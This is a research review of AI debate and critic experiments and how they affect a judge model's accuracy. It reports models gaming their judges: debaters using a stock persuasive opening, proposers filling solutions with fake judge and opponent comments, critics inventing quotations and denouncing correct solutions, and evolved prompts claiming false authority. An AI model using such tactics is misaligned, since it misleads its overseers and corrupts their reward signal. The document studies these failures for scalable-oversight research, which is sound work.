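Kenton and colleagues think persuasiveness matters more on reading tasks because the judge depends on the debaters for facts it cannot get elsewhere. On closed tasks, the judge can ignore the debaters and work out its own answer, or fail to follow a good argument. They read 24 debates on closed tasks in which Gemini Pro 1.5 had given the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 debates about formal logic, the verdict was wrong because the judge made a logical error, and often the honest debater had already pointed out the flaw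 in its opponent's reasoning. A more persuasive honest debater might have convinced the judge, but it would have had no missing evidence to supply. Six of the 12 debates on common misconceptions involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater could interpret in its own favor.

Other researchers later repeated the persuasiveness test using only school mathematics. They generated wrong answers with false proofs for 100 problems, so that debaters had a correct and an incorrect solution to defend in each debate. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, debated in single-turn exchanges, and four models judged them. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and didn't reliably beat the judge working alone. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

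The replication also gave a reason to doubt that persuasiveness measures skill. The GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge with the larger Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but neither Llama judge did. If debaters are rated higher partly for sounding like the judge, there is little reason to expect higher-rated debaters to make the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspected something similar when their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest. But like the five-debater experiment, the replication compared different models and did not vary how arguments were selected, so it does not show the effect of picking a model's most persuasive arguments.

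### What later work changed

None of these experiments changed the debaters' weights. Arnesen and colleagues later trained a debater on hidden stories and found that judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, so the positive trend on reading tasks did not depend on best-of-n.

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues also gave a more specific account of when debate works without hidden text. They tested five pairings of debater and judge on code and logic problems. Debate beat consultancy in the three pairings that involved the most capable models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, debate made no difference, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique to read.

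This fits the failures of 2024. A debater that understands a problem no better than the judge can tell the judge little that is useful, and a judge that can't or doesn't check an argument gains little from a good one. The result also suggests that Khan and colleagues were right to expect more from stronger models. As in their experiments, however, the back-and-forth contributed little. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable loss when they removed the rebuttals, since a single critique provided most of the benefit.

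Debate between stronger models still doesn't reliably make judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text, and asked judges for their answers before and after reading each debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy started at about the same level and fell to 79%, although this drop was not quite statistically significant. Both judges read debates by the same model, so the debaters' skill can't explain why one judge improved and the other apparently got worse.

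## Does training debaters on their wins make the judge more accurate?

Anthropic and, later, Arnesen and colleagues went beyond best-of-n and trained debaters on QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. A European group evolved debaters' prompts over many generations. All three groups assigned each debater an answer to defend, so training could teach a debater to argue better but not to pick the right answer.

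### Anthropic's Claude 2 debaters

In Anthropic's 2023 update, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes debaters fine-tuned from Claude 2. Each wrote one argument without seeing the other side's, because earlier debaters at the company had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. The team trained them by reinforcement learning on 1,586 questions and tested them on 500 new ones. The reward for each argument depended on how far the judge scored its answer above the opposing answer.

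Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection each raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and a trained debater still became more persuasive when it could pick the best of several arguments. In slides on the same work, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) put the gain from optimization at about 100 Elo points.

The judge also became more accurate, but the team was training the judge as well as the debaters. The judge learned to predict the correct answer from the two arguments, and its accuracy on the test questions rose from 73.1% before training to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A blind judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the judge had become better at reading arguments rather than at guessing answers. Bowman concluded that the whole system had become better at truth-seeking, even though dishonest debaters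 had become more effective.

That is true of the whole system, but it doesn't show that training the debaters helped. The three accuracy figures compare three versions of the judge on the same pool of debaters, so they measure the effect of training the judge. Isolating the debaters' contribution requires comparing weaker and stronger debaters with the same judge. Radhakrishnan did this and saw no strong relationship between the debaters' Elo and the judge's accuracy, probably, he thought, because the models of the time had limited abilities. Arnesen and colleagues therefore count the experiment as a failure to show that training debaters helps, although its headline accuracy rose by about as much as theirs later did.

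The update's comment section describes an early case of judge exploitation. Before the team began training the judge, debaters with the wrong answer learned a stock opening that strongly swayed it. They granted that the other answer might look correct at first glance, then claimed that a closer look at the passage favored their own. The problem disappeared once the team trained the judge alongside the debaters. Presumably a judge that learns from correct answers can come to treat such an opening as a sign of a wrong answer, since debaters with the wrong answer kept using it.

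This remedy requires known answers. For questions without them, Anthropic planned to train the judge on topics with known answers, freeze it, and then continue training the debaters on a new topic. The frozen judge could not adapt to any new ways of winning that the debaters learned.

### Training a small debater against a frozen judge

Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge frozen while the debaters trained. Their debater was Llama3-8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. They first trained the debater to imitate 2,574 speeches. Most came from Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debaters, which had chosen the best of 32 arguments, and the rest came from human debaters. The debater then learned from debates against itself.

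Each debate has two turns. Both sides open without seeing the other's speech, and then both reply. To find out which speeches help, the researchers pick one side as the target and have it write two alternative openings, then two alternative replies for each opening. This produces four complete transcripts. The judge reads each one and gives its confidence in the target's answer.

Suppose confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two transcripts that share one opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two that share the other. Each opening's score is the average of its two transcripts, so the openings score 0.7 and 0.4, while each reply keeps the score of its own transcript. One debate therefore gives three comparisons, one between the openings (0.7 against 0.4) and one between each pair of replies (0.8 against 0.6, and 0.5 against 0.3).

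The training method is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). Standard DPO takes two outputs, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to write the better one relative to the worse one. It ignores how much better that output was. Arnesen and colleagues had the judge's confidence for both speeches, r₁ and r₂, and turned the difference into a target:

target preference = σ(γ(r₁ − r₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

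For debate, they set γ to 7. If the judge's confidence is 0.80 after one speech and 0.60 after the other, the target is about an 80% preference for the better speech. If the confidences are 0.61 and 0.60, the target is only 52%. Standard DPO would treat the better speech as certainly preferred in both cases.

The model's own preference comes from how training has changed its probabilities. If Δ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to write a speech than it was before DPO, then

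model's preference = σ(β(Δ₁ − Δ₂)), with β = 0.5.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the model's preference and the target, with a small extra term that favors the better speech. In the 80% case, the model would have to raise the odds of the better speech against the worse one by a factor of about 16 to match the target exactly. Using the judge's confidence in this way produced stronger debaters. In a trial with one round of training, two other graded versions of the reward beat standard DPO in 71% and 67% of debates, and both narrowly lost to the version the researchers adopted.

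The full training had two rounds, each adding 7,512 comparisons from both sides of 1,252 questions. That amounts to about 20,000 verdicts from the judge, which is enough to teach the debater which arguments tend to win with this judge, but far too few to search exhaustively for the judge's weaknesses.

### A large gain in win rate and a small one in accuracy

Arnesen and colleagues tested checkpoints from the final round on 433 new questions. Against the other checkpoints, the model that had only imitated speeches had a win rate of 31%, and the fully trained model had a win rate of 67%. When these two debated each other, the trained model won 82.5% of the time. When each model debated itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained model than with the imitation model, or about 17 more correct answers out of 433.

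The gains look lopsided partly because of how the researchers counted wins. Two debaters argued each question twice, swapping sides, and the one in whom the judge had higher average confidence won. Under this rule, a debater with a slight but consistent advantage can win most questions without that advantage changing many verdicts in self-play.

The accuracy gain is very unlikely to be noise in these debates (p < 10⁻⁶). The p-value doesn't measure how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training, because the checkpoints all come from one run. But the researchers also trained a separate model for one-turn debates, and the judge's accuracy again rose with the debater's strength.

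Nobody ever told the debaters the correct answers, and the judge never trained on their speeches. This makes the result more useful than Anthropic's for questions that nobody can answer, though the gain is small.

The results also bear on the worry that a debater persuades best when it argues for what it believes. Arnesen and colleagues had the imitation model choose which answer it would rather defend, and it chose correctly 66% of the time. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on the questions where the model chose correctly and 65.7% on those where it chose wrongly. If the judge had only been picking up the debater's preference, it should have been wrong more often than right on the second group. Accuracy also rose significantly with debater skill on both groups. The choice is a rough measure of belief, however, because the researchers had trained the model to defend answers rather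 than find them.

A more serious limitation is that the debater was much weaker than the judge, and its only advantage was being able to read the story. The experiment therefore shows that training a weak model to win debates can teach it to pass on information, but it doesn't test whether debate helps a judge supervise a model that reasons better than the judge does. Arnesen and colleagues also leave open the possibility that stronger debaters could learn to win with obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning whose flaw an honest opponent cannot easily point out.

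In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, co-author Julian Michael pointed out another gap. These experiments made the supervisor more accurate, but the eventual aim is to use the supervisor to make the model itself more accurate. He also thought that models were still poor debaters and judges, and that getting debate to work might take as much human feedback as companies already use to train their chatbots.

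### How much of the benefit comes from refutation?

To find out why debate works, Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants. At the start of training, the judge sided with the consultant only 36% of the time, perhaps because it had learned from speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo and tended to reject those of a weaker model. By the end, the judge sided with the consultant about half the time but was no more accurate.

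If the judge's accuracy stayed at 68%, its average over all checkpoints, it would have accepted 54% of correct consultants and 18% of incorrect ones when the consultants' win rate was 36%. At a win rate of 50%, it would have accepted 68% and 32%. Training would then have raised both acceptance rates by 14 percentage points without making the judge any better at telling correct consultants from incorrect ones. Khan and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, but their judge was much more likely to agree with consultants.

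In ordinary consultancy, unlike in debate, the judge hears only one side, has nothing to compare it with, and gets no rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences with two new versions of consultancy, which use the same consultants but show their speeches to the judge differently.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's speeches | 68% |
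| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's speeches separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' speeches together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides' speeches together, with replies to the opponent | 77% |

Ensembled consultancy corrects for a judge that generally overestimates or underestimates how likely consultants are to be right. Suppose the judge gives a correct consultant an 80% chance of being right and an incorrect one 60%. In single consultancy it accepts both, so it is right half the time. If it averages the two estimates, the correct answer gets 80% from its own consultant and 40% from the other, or 60% overall, and the judge chooses correctly. Averaging added 4 points of accuracy, and letting the judge compare the same speeches side by side added 3 more.

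Everything specific to debate, including both refutation and the effect of training against an opponent, accounts for only the remaining 2 points. One-turn debates help separate these two effects because neither side can reply to the other. The judge was just as accurate after one turn as after two, so the replies seem to have contributed little.

In the one-turn format, a debate and a double consultancy look identical to the judge, and only the training differs. Accuracy was the same at the start. From halfway through training, every debate checkpoint led to higher accuracy than every consultancy checkpoint, although the difference from the last consultancy checkpoint was not statistically significant. So an opponent may be useful during training even if its rebuttals don't help the judge. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that showing the judge both sides helps.

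An example debate suggests why the replies helped so little. The question is why a family is traveling together, and the possible answers are to colonize new planets and to make money. In its reply, each debater accuses the other of misinterpreting a character's words. The judge can't read the story, so the matching accusations don't help it choose between the answers.

### What did winning teach the debaters?

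The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitation model did. Consultants used 70% fewer quotes by the end of training, although this trend was noisy and barely significant. They also became repetitive. In the fully trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first.

Arnesen and colleagues think that having an opponent discourages debaters from using tactics such as repetition and unsupported claims, because these look weak beside a speech backed by evidence. A tactic that works equally well for true and false answers can't help the judge tell them apart, so rewarding it shouldn't improve accuracy. Quotes, by contrast, should favor the side that is right.

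The debaters' doubling of quoted text could still partly reflect a quirk of the judge. The judge's instructions described verified quotes as genuine evidence, and a debater could exploit that by quoting long passages whether or not they were relevant. The rise in accuracy suggests that many of the added quotes did help the judge. The debaters' tactics also transferred to a second judge much better than the consultants' did.

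In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, debaters quoted about as much throughout training. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them and thought the debaters were getting better at finding evidence, but the judge's accuracy did not clearly rise as they got stronger. One explanation is that Claude 2 already quoted enough, while the much smaller Llama model had to learn to. If so, the 4-point gain comes from teaching a weak debater a basic skill, and a stronger debater would gain less. The two experiments also differ in their judges, training methods and number of turns, so this explanation is only a guess, but it fits Khan and colleagues' results, in which selection clearly helped middling debaters and made little difference to the best.

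### Evolving prompts instead of weights

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, changed the model's instructions but not its weights. They began with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven families of tactics, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One prompt told the debater to use logical deduction, another told it that it was God, and another told it that its father had died the day before. Prompts competed in debates about QuALITY stories. After each generation, the researchers dropped the worse half of each family, and a language model wrote new prompts modeled on the survivors. This quality-diversity method selects prompts within each family so that one successful style can't take over the population. The seventh family was a control, in which the researchers kept the worst prompts instead of the best.

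They ran this process for 20 generations with one of two goals. Under the persuasion goal, a prompt gained Elo by winning. Under the truth goal, two prompts formed a team and gained Elo when the judge reached the correct answer. The debaters, prompt-writers and judges were Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters.

Evolving prompts for persuasion made them win more debates. Excluding the control family, the evolved prompts averaged 544 Elo, while the same number of prompts written without selection averaged 412, a lead that implies a win rate of about 68%. In one set of runs, prompts with higher Elo also led to higher judge accuracy on test questions, with a correlation of 0.89. But that correlation covers all seven families, including the one that the researchers kept deliberately bad. Prompts that produce incoherent arguments will lose debates and confuse the judge, so a high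 correlation is weak evidence about how the best prompts affect the judge.

The main comparison is of the generalization gap, which is judge accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on new ones. A large gap means the prompts fit the training questions too closely. The table shows the gap under the persuasion goal minus the gap under the truth goal, in percentage points, so a negative number means the gap was smaller under the persuasion goal.

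| Training questions | 7B model | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −13.9 | −1.8 | −9.7 |
| 5 | −7.4 | −1.9 | +3.7 |
| 10 | −5.8 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| 100 | −0.6 | +1.6 | −3.2 |

Persuasion comes out ahead in 10 of the 12 conditions. But the headline figure of 13.94 points comes from the smallest model, with three training and three test questions. With 100 of each, the average advantage is less than one point. The confidence intervals don't fully reflect the uncertainty from using so few questions, because Reedi and colleagues calculated them by resampling the 15 best strategies, not the questions.

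We should also expect a small gap between accuracy on the training questions and on new ones under the persuasion goal, because evolution for persuasion never uses the correct answers and so can't overfit to them. Evolution for truth selects prompts that gave high accuracy on the training questions, and some of that accuracy is luck that won't recur. A process that taught the debaters nothing useful would also show a gap of about zero. The better evidence is that prompts evolved for persuasion often matched or beat prompts evolved for truth in accuracy on new questions, even though only the latter were selected using the correct answers.

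Besides having different goals, the two versions gave the prompt-writing model different instructions. One asked for more persuasive prompts and the other for more truth-seeking pairs.

### New questions, same judge

A debater can overfit to its training questions or to its judge. Reedi and colleagues tested for the first by using new questions, but they kept the same judge. Suppose the judge tends to believe any debater who claims to be an expert. A prompt that exploits this will win just as often on new questions as on old ones. In self-play both sides can make the same claim, so the gap in accuracy between old and new questions may also be close to zero, even though the tactic depends entirely on that judge.

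In an example run with the 7B model, evolved prompts based on rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but deception prompts overtook them in the last two. The later deception prompts told debaters to present themselves as leading authorities, cite their achievements and stress that experts agreed with them, none of which is relevant to what happens in a story. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimizing for persuasion alone because it can encourage deception.

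Prompts also grew longer. In a run with the 72B model, the average rationality prompt went from about 10 words to more than 200. Longer instructions may be more useful, and the researchers limited each argument to 150 words to reduce the judge's bias toward length. But longer prompts were not always much better. In one example from the deception family, the original prompt "You try to manipulate" still had a rating of 628 after 15 generations, while longer competing prompts had ratings from 619 to 645.

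In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained a model on mathematics problems. The gap between rewards on training problems and new ones was smaller when a model judge gave the reward than when the reward came from the correct answers. But in the same set of experiments, a proposer trained without an opponent quickly learned to exploit the judge, and its tricks also worked on new problems because the judge made the same mistakes there.

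## Does an opponent stop reinforcement learning from exploiting the judge?

Arnesen and colleagues told each debater which answer to defend, so training could improve its arguments but not its answers. Several experiments in 2026 used a frozen judge and the proposer-critic format, in which the model chooses its own answer. Comparing proposers trained with and without a critic shows whether an opponent prevents exploitation of the judge. In the largest experiment, the critic mostly prevented it, but the critic also learned to exploit the judge, and the researchers had to keep its critiques very short.

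### Training a proposer without an opponent

At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out test problems. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded a model for matching them.

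Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising during training, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones also fell steadily, so the proposer was gaining more approval from a judge that was getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The proposer learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and declare that a problem was flawed. Its most common trick was to write comments in the voice of the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

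In one example, a boss places nine letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer reasoned that any combination of the first seven letters could be left, with letter 9 always typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it partway through the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all combinations gives 704. The proposer had no opponent, but it filled much of its solution with imagined comments from an opponent and the judge, all agreeing that 128 was right. The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer.

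Kenton and colleagues tried two other remedies without a critic. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, but the proposer learned to exploit this even faster. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because following the format left less effort for the mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. Zhou (2026) makes a similar argument in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* about models that train on their own verdicts without a reference answer. Such training relies on the assumption that a model's opinion of an answer tracks its correctness, and Zhou argues that this assumption fails for structural reasons.

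### What changed when the critic joined

In the debate version, the same model plays the proposer and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. Both can reason privately before they write. For each problem, the researchers pick one turn at random, keep everything before it fixed and sample several versions of that turn. They continue the debate from each version and update the model on that turn alone, so about half of the training is on solutions and half on critiques.

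With a critic, the proposer reached higher accuracy and maintained it. The judge's verdicts also stayed correlated with the truth for much longer.

| Source of the reward | Highest proposer accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 77.30% |

Adding the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers:

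(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

This percentage is less certain than it looks, because the last row of the table comes from a single training run. If that row's true value were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the critic would have recovered about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although the problem's difficulty affects them all. They also pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, although the four differed in word limits or prompts.

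The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points. They found each run's peak by checking accuracy against the correct answers. Without those answers, nobody would know when to stop training, and a model trained too long without a critic would get worse while its reward still looked good.

Some of this stability could come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in debate to keep the two players stable, and spent only half of the training on solutions. A model that changes more slowly takes longer to learn how to exploit the judge. A run without a critic but with equally slow updates would show how much this matters. Slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the debate-trained proposer reached its higher peak about 40% of the way through training and then held it.

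The researchers also paired proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. Early in training, later versions of each did better against the same opponent. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the proposer after about 40%. The researchers saw no clear sign that the two were endlessly adapting to each other's latest tactics. They do not know why accuracy levelled off instead of continuing towards the 77% reached by training on correct answers.

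One debate from late in training shows how a critic can help. The problem asked for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer found a lower limit for one quantity and assumed that the numbers could reach it. Its answer, about 15.86, was close to the true minimum of about 15.97. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that at this value a certain cubic equation has only one real root, but a valid solution needs three. The judge checked the claim and rejected the solution. A judge reading the solution alone could easily have missed this error.

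The debate-trained proposer no longer wrote the fake comments that the other proposer relied on, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, and the judge found this convincing. The critic also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

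### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues tested a less capable supervisor by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer exploited this judge very quickly. The judge was harder to exploit with a critic, and harder still when the proposer could also reply to the critique. Proposer accuracy improved in the same order, and with the reply it came close to the accuracy reached with the normal judge and a critic.

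In preliminary experiments, the reply did not help the normal judge. This matches what Elasky and colleagues found for rebuttals, but their critics had not been trained to win. A reply may be most useful when a critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't detect the bluff alone.

The critic often bluffed when arguing to the weakened judge. It made up quotations, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Most of its valid criticisms only pointed out copying mistakes. The proposer used the same style in its replies and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics after reading a reply than after reading only the critique.

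In one of these debates, the critic told the judge to look carefully at a derivative but named no mistake in it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and explained its purpose. The judge correctly accepted the solution. The reply contained no new mathematics, but it may have kept the judge from treating the vague warning as evidence of an error.

The order of the results has another possible explanation. When the researchers add a reply, they train three turns instead of two, so only about a third of the training goes into the original solution. This slower training could delay exploitation, which would give the three-turn version an advantage even if the replies did not help the judge.

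Kenton and colleagues also instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, to see whether the reward would override the instruction. Its early solutions were bad, and it sometimes remarked that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked about as high as a normally prompted proposer's. This is a mild test, because a written instruction is easier to unlearn than a goal acquired during earlier training. Kenton and colleagues note that debate can also fail if the two players cooperate to fool the judge instead of trying to win.

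### Critics exploit the judge too

The critic is rewarded only for what the proposer loses, so it gains nothing by admitting that a solution is correct. If it admits this and all eight votes accept the solution, its reward is zero. If it invents a flaw instead, its reward is 0.125 when one vote changes and still zero when none do.

The critic's instructions didn't make up for this. The default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and that misleading the judge would be a failure. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. It behaved the same way when a different prompt told it to make the strongest case against the solution.

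Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments without a limit on critique length, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, and proposer accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers think that training with debate will probably lead to judge exploitation unless the rules restrict the players. Their main result therefore comes from a protocol already adjusted to remove a known failure. A different judge might have a weakness that a word limit wouldn't stop the critic from exploiting.

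A 100-word critique is long enough to name one false step, but it may be too short to show why a subtle argument fails. If so, the judge will accept some wrong solutions that a longer explanation would have exposed.

The critic has an advantage besides length. It reads the solution before choosing its attack, so the proposer has to prepare for every attack in advance. This is partly intentional. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, and they want solutions that can withstand such attacks. They were less pleased that the critic relied so much on capital letters and on calling flaws catastrophic and irrefutable.

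Kenton and colleagues tested an obvious alternative, which is to use the correct answers to reward the critic for the truth. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic. The critic learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was correct when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Since the critic could recognize wrong solutions, the difficulty lay in convincing the judge. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy for the critic to learn from.

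Part of the difficulty may be that the judge is told to decide whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is sound. A flawed argument can still reach the right number, so even after the critic exposes a flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is wrong. In the original idea of debate, the judge only has to check the one small point on which the players disagree.

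### How can a proposer improve when the critic misleads the judge?

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment that another team ran at about the same time. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition questions. The team tested a short debate, with a solution and a critique, and a long one that added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic.

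The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in both versions of debate, ending higher than without a critic but lower than with training on the correct answers. But in the long debates, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

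The proposer can still improve under such a judge because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. Suppose a fraction p of the proposer's solutions is correct, and the judge accepts a fraction a of the correct solutions and a fraction b of the wrong ones. The average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. Correct solutions earn more than this average by

a − [pa + (1 − p)b] = (1 − p)(a − b).

Training makes solutions more common when they earn more reward than average. In a simple model, each kind of solution grows in proportion to this advantage. If p is the fraction of solutions that are correct, and correct and incorrect solutions earn average rewards a and b, then p changes at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(a − b). Correct solutions therefore become more common whenever a is larger than b, even if both are small.

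The Qwen team's training method worked similarly. It generated eight debates for each problem and subtracted the average reward from each proposer's reward, so a critic that lowered all the rewards by the same amount would not have changed what the proposer learned.

The table shows three judges with made-up acceptance rates. In each case 80% of the proposer's solutions are correct.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference | Judge accuracy |
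|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player exploits the judge | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 84% |
| The proposer exploits the judge | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 77% |
| The critic exploits the judge | 20% | 2% | 18 points | 36% |

The judge in the middle row is right far more often than the one in the bottom row, but the proposer can learn nothing about correctness from it. The judge in the bottom row is wrong about most solutions but still rewards correct ones more often than wrong ones. If the proposer finds a trick that makes a judge accept wrong solutions more often than correct ones, the difference turns negative and training makes the proposer's answers worse.

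A very harsh judge still makes learning slower. Suppose four of the eight solutions to a problem are correct and the judge either accepts or rejects each one. With the acceptance rates in the bottom row, the judge rejects all eight about 38% of the time, and when that happens the proposer learns nothing from that problem. With the rates in the top row, the judge gives all eight the same verdict only about 2% of the time.

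Too much exploitation by the critic can also stop the proposer from improving. If an attack works equally well against correct and wrong solutions, correctness no longer affects the reward, and other features, such as style, may determine it instead. This could explain why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind experiments without word limits, although the researchers have not traced the cause. The Qwen proposer might also have stopped improving with longer training.

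The experiment is small, and the researchers describe it as an illustration. The plotted runs all used a single random seed. The researchers also spent more time improving the prompts for debate than for the version without a critic, which may have favored debate. When they replaced the Llama judge with a copy of the Qwen debater, the judge was almost always right at the start, and the training methods no longer differed clearly. The critic still learned to make this judge reject correct solutions, but more slowly.

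### The last word and the reward for attacking

The Qwen team blames the spurious attacks on its debate setup, in which the critic was rewarded only for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong and always spoke last. A false accusation is especially useful when nobody can answer it, which explains why the critic learned to save its attack for the end.

The DeepMind results fit this explanation. In the version that best protected the weakened judge, the proposer had the last word. But that version also had an extra turn, so the benefit may have come from the additional argument rather than the speaking order. Neither team tested this by training the same models with the same number of turns and changing only who spoke last.

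The Qwen team suggests having both sides write their final statements at the same time, or penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. Simultaneous statements would keep the critic from having the last word but would still reward it for attacking correct solutions. A penalty would require someone to decide which criticisms are spurious, and if that is the same judge, the players can try to exploit that decision too. The team doesn't know whether such changes would make the protocol robust or only make its failures subtler.

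Letting the critic agree with the proposer is not enough either. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary experiments, the results were similar to or worse than those without a critic.

### Why did the two studies reach different conclusions?

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate reduces judge exploitation. They describe the Qwen experiment as showing higher proposer accuracy together with worsening exploitation.

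| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Longest visible critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Proposer accuracy without a critic | Peaked, then fell | Kept rising |
| Proposer accuracy with a critic | Peaked higher and stayed there | Rose further |
| Judge with a critic | Stayed accurate for much longer | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

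Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, and they think this is why the team weakened it by limiting how long it could reason. Their own model still had a lot to learn about solving problems and criticizing solutions.

That could explain why debate brought different gains in accuracy, but it doesn't explain the critic's behavior very well. The DeepMind critics also overwhelmed the judge on the harder problems when they could write as much as they liked. The limit on their length is a more direct explanation. The judge matters too, since the DeepMind critic relied much more on bluffing once the researchers weakened the judge.

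The Qwen proposer also kept improving without a critic, so that experiment had no collapse for a critic to prevent, though longer training might have produced one. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, proposers reached higher accuracy with a critic, and critics without tight limits learned to mislead the judge. Only the DeepMind study tested whether a critic can keep the proposer from exploiting the judge, and it found that a critic did so for one family of models on one kind of task.

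### Does the critic need to be optimized?

A critic could help by giving the judge useful information, or by continually adapting to the proposer's tricks. Arcadia Alignment tried to separate these effects without training any weights. It applied best-of-n selection to each player separately, using the collection of solutions, critiques and rebuttals described earlier.

The procedure works backward from the judge's scores:

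1. For every pair of a solution and a critique, the judge gives a probability that the solution is correct.
2. For each solution, the researchers average these probabilities over its critiques. To simulate a stronger critic, they give more weight to the critiques that lowered the judge's score the most.
3. They use these averages to rank the solutions, and apply best-of-n selection to the proposer.
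4. They calculate how likely the selected solution is to be correct.

The weights follow from the earlier uⁿ rule for best-of-n, applied to a finite pool. If a solution is r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, drawing n times with replacement and keeping the best selects it with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has an 18% chance of being selected at n = 10, compared with 2% at n = 1. The same formula with the ranking reversed gives the weights for critiques. The researchers can therefore adjust how strongly either player is optimized without generating new text.

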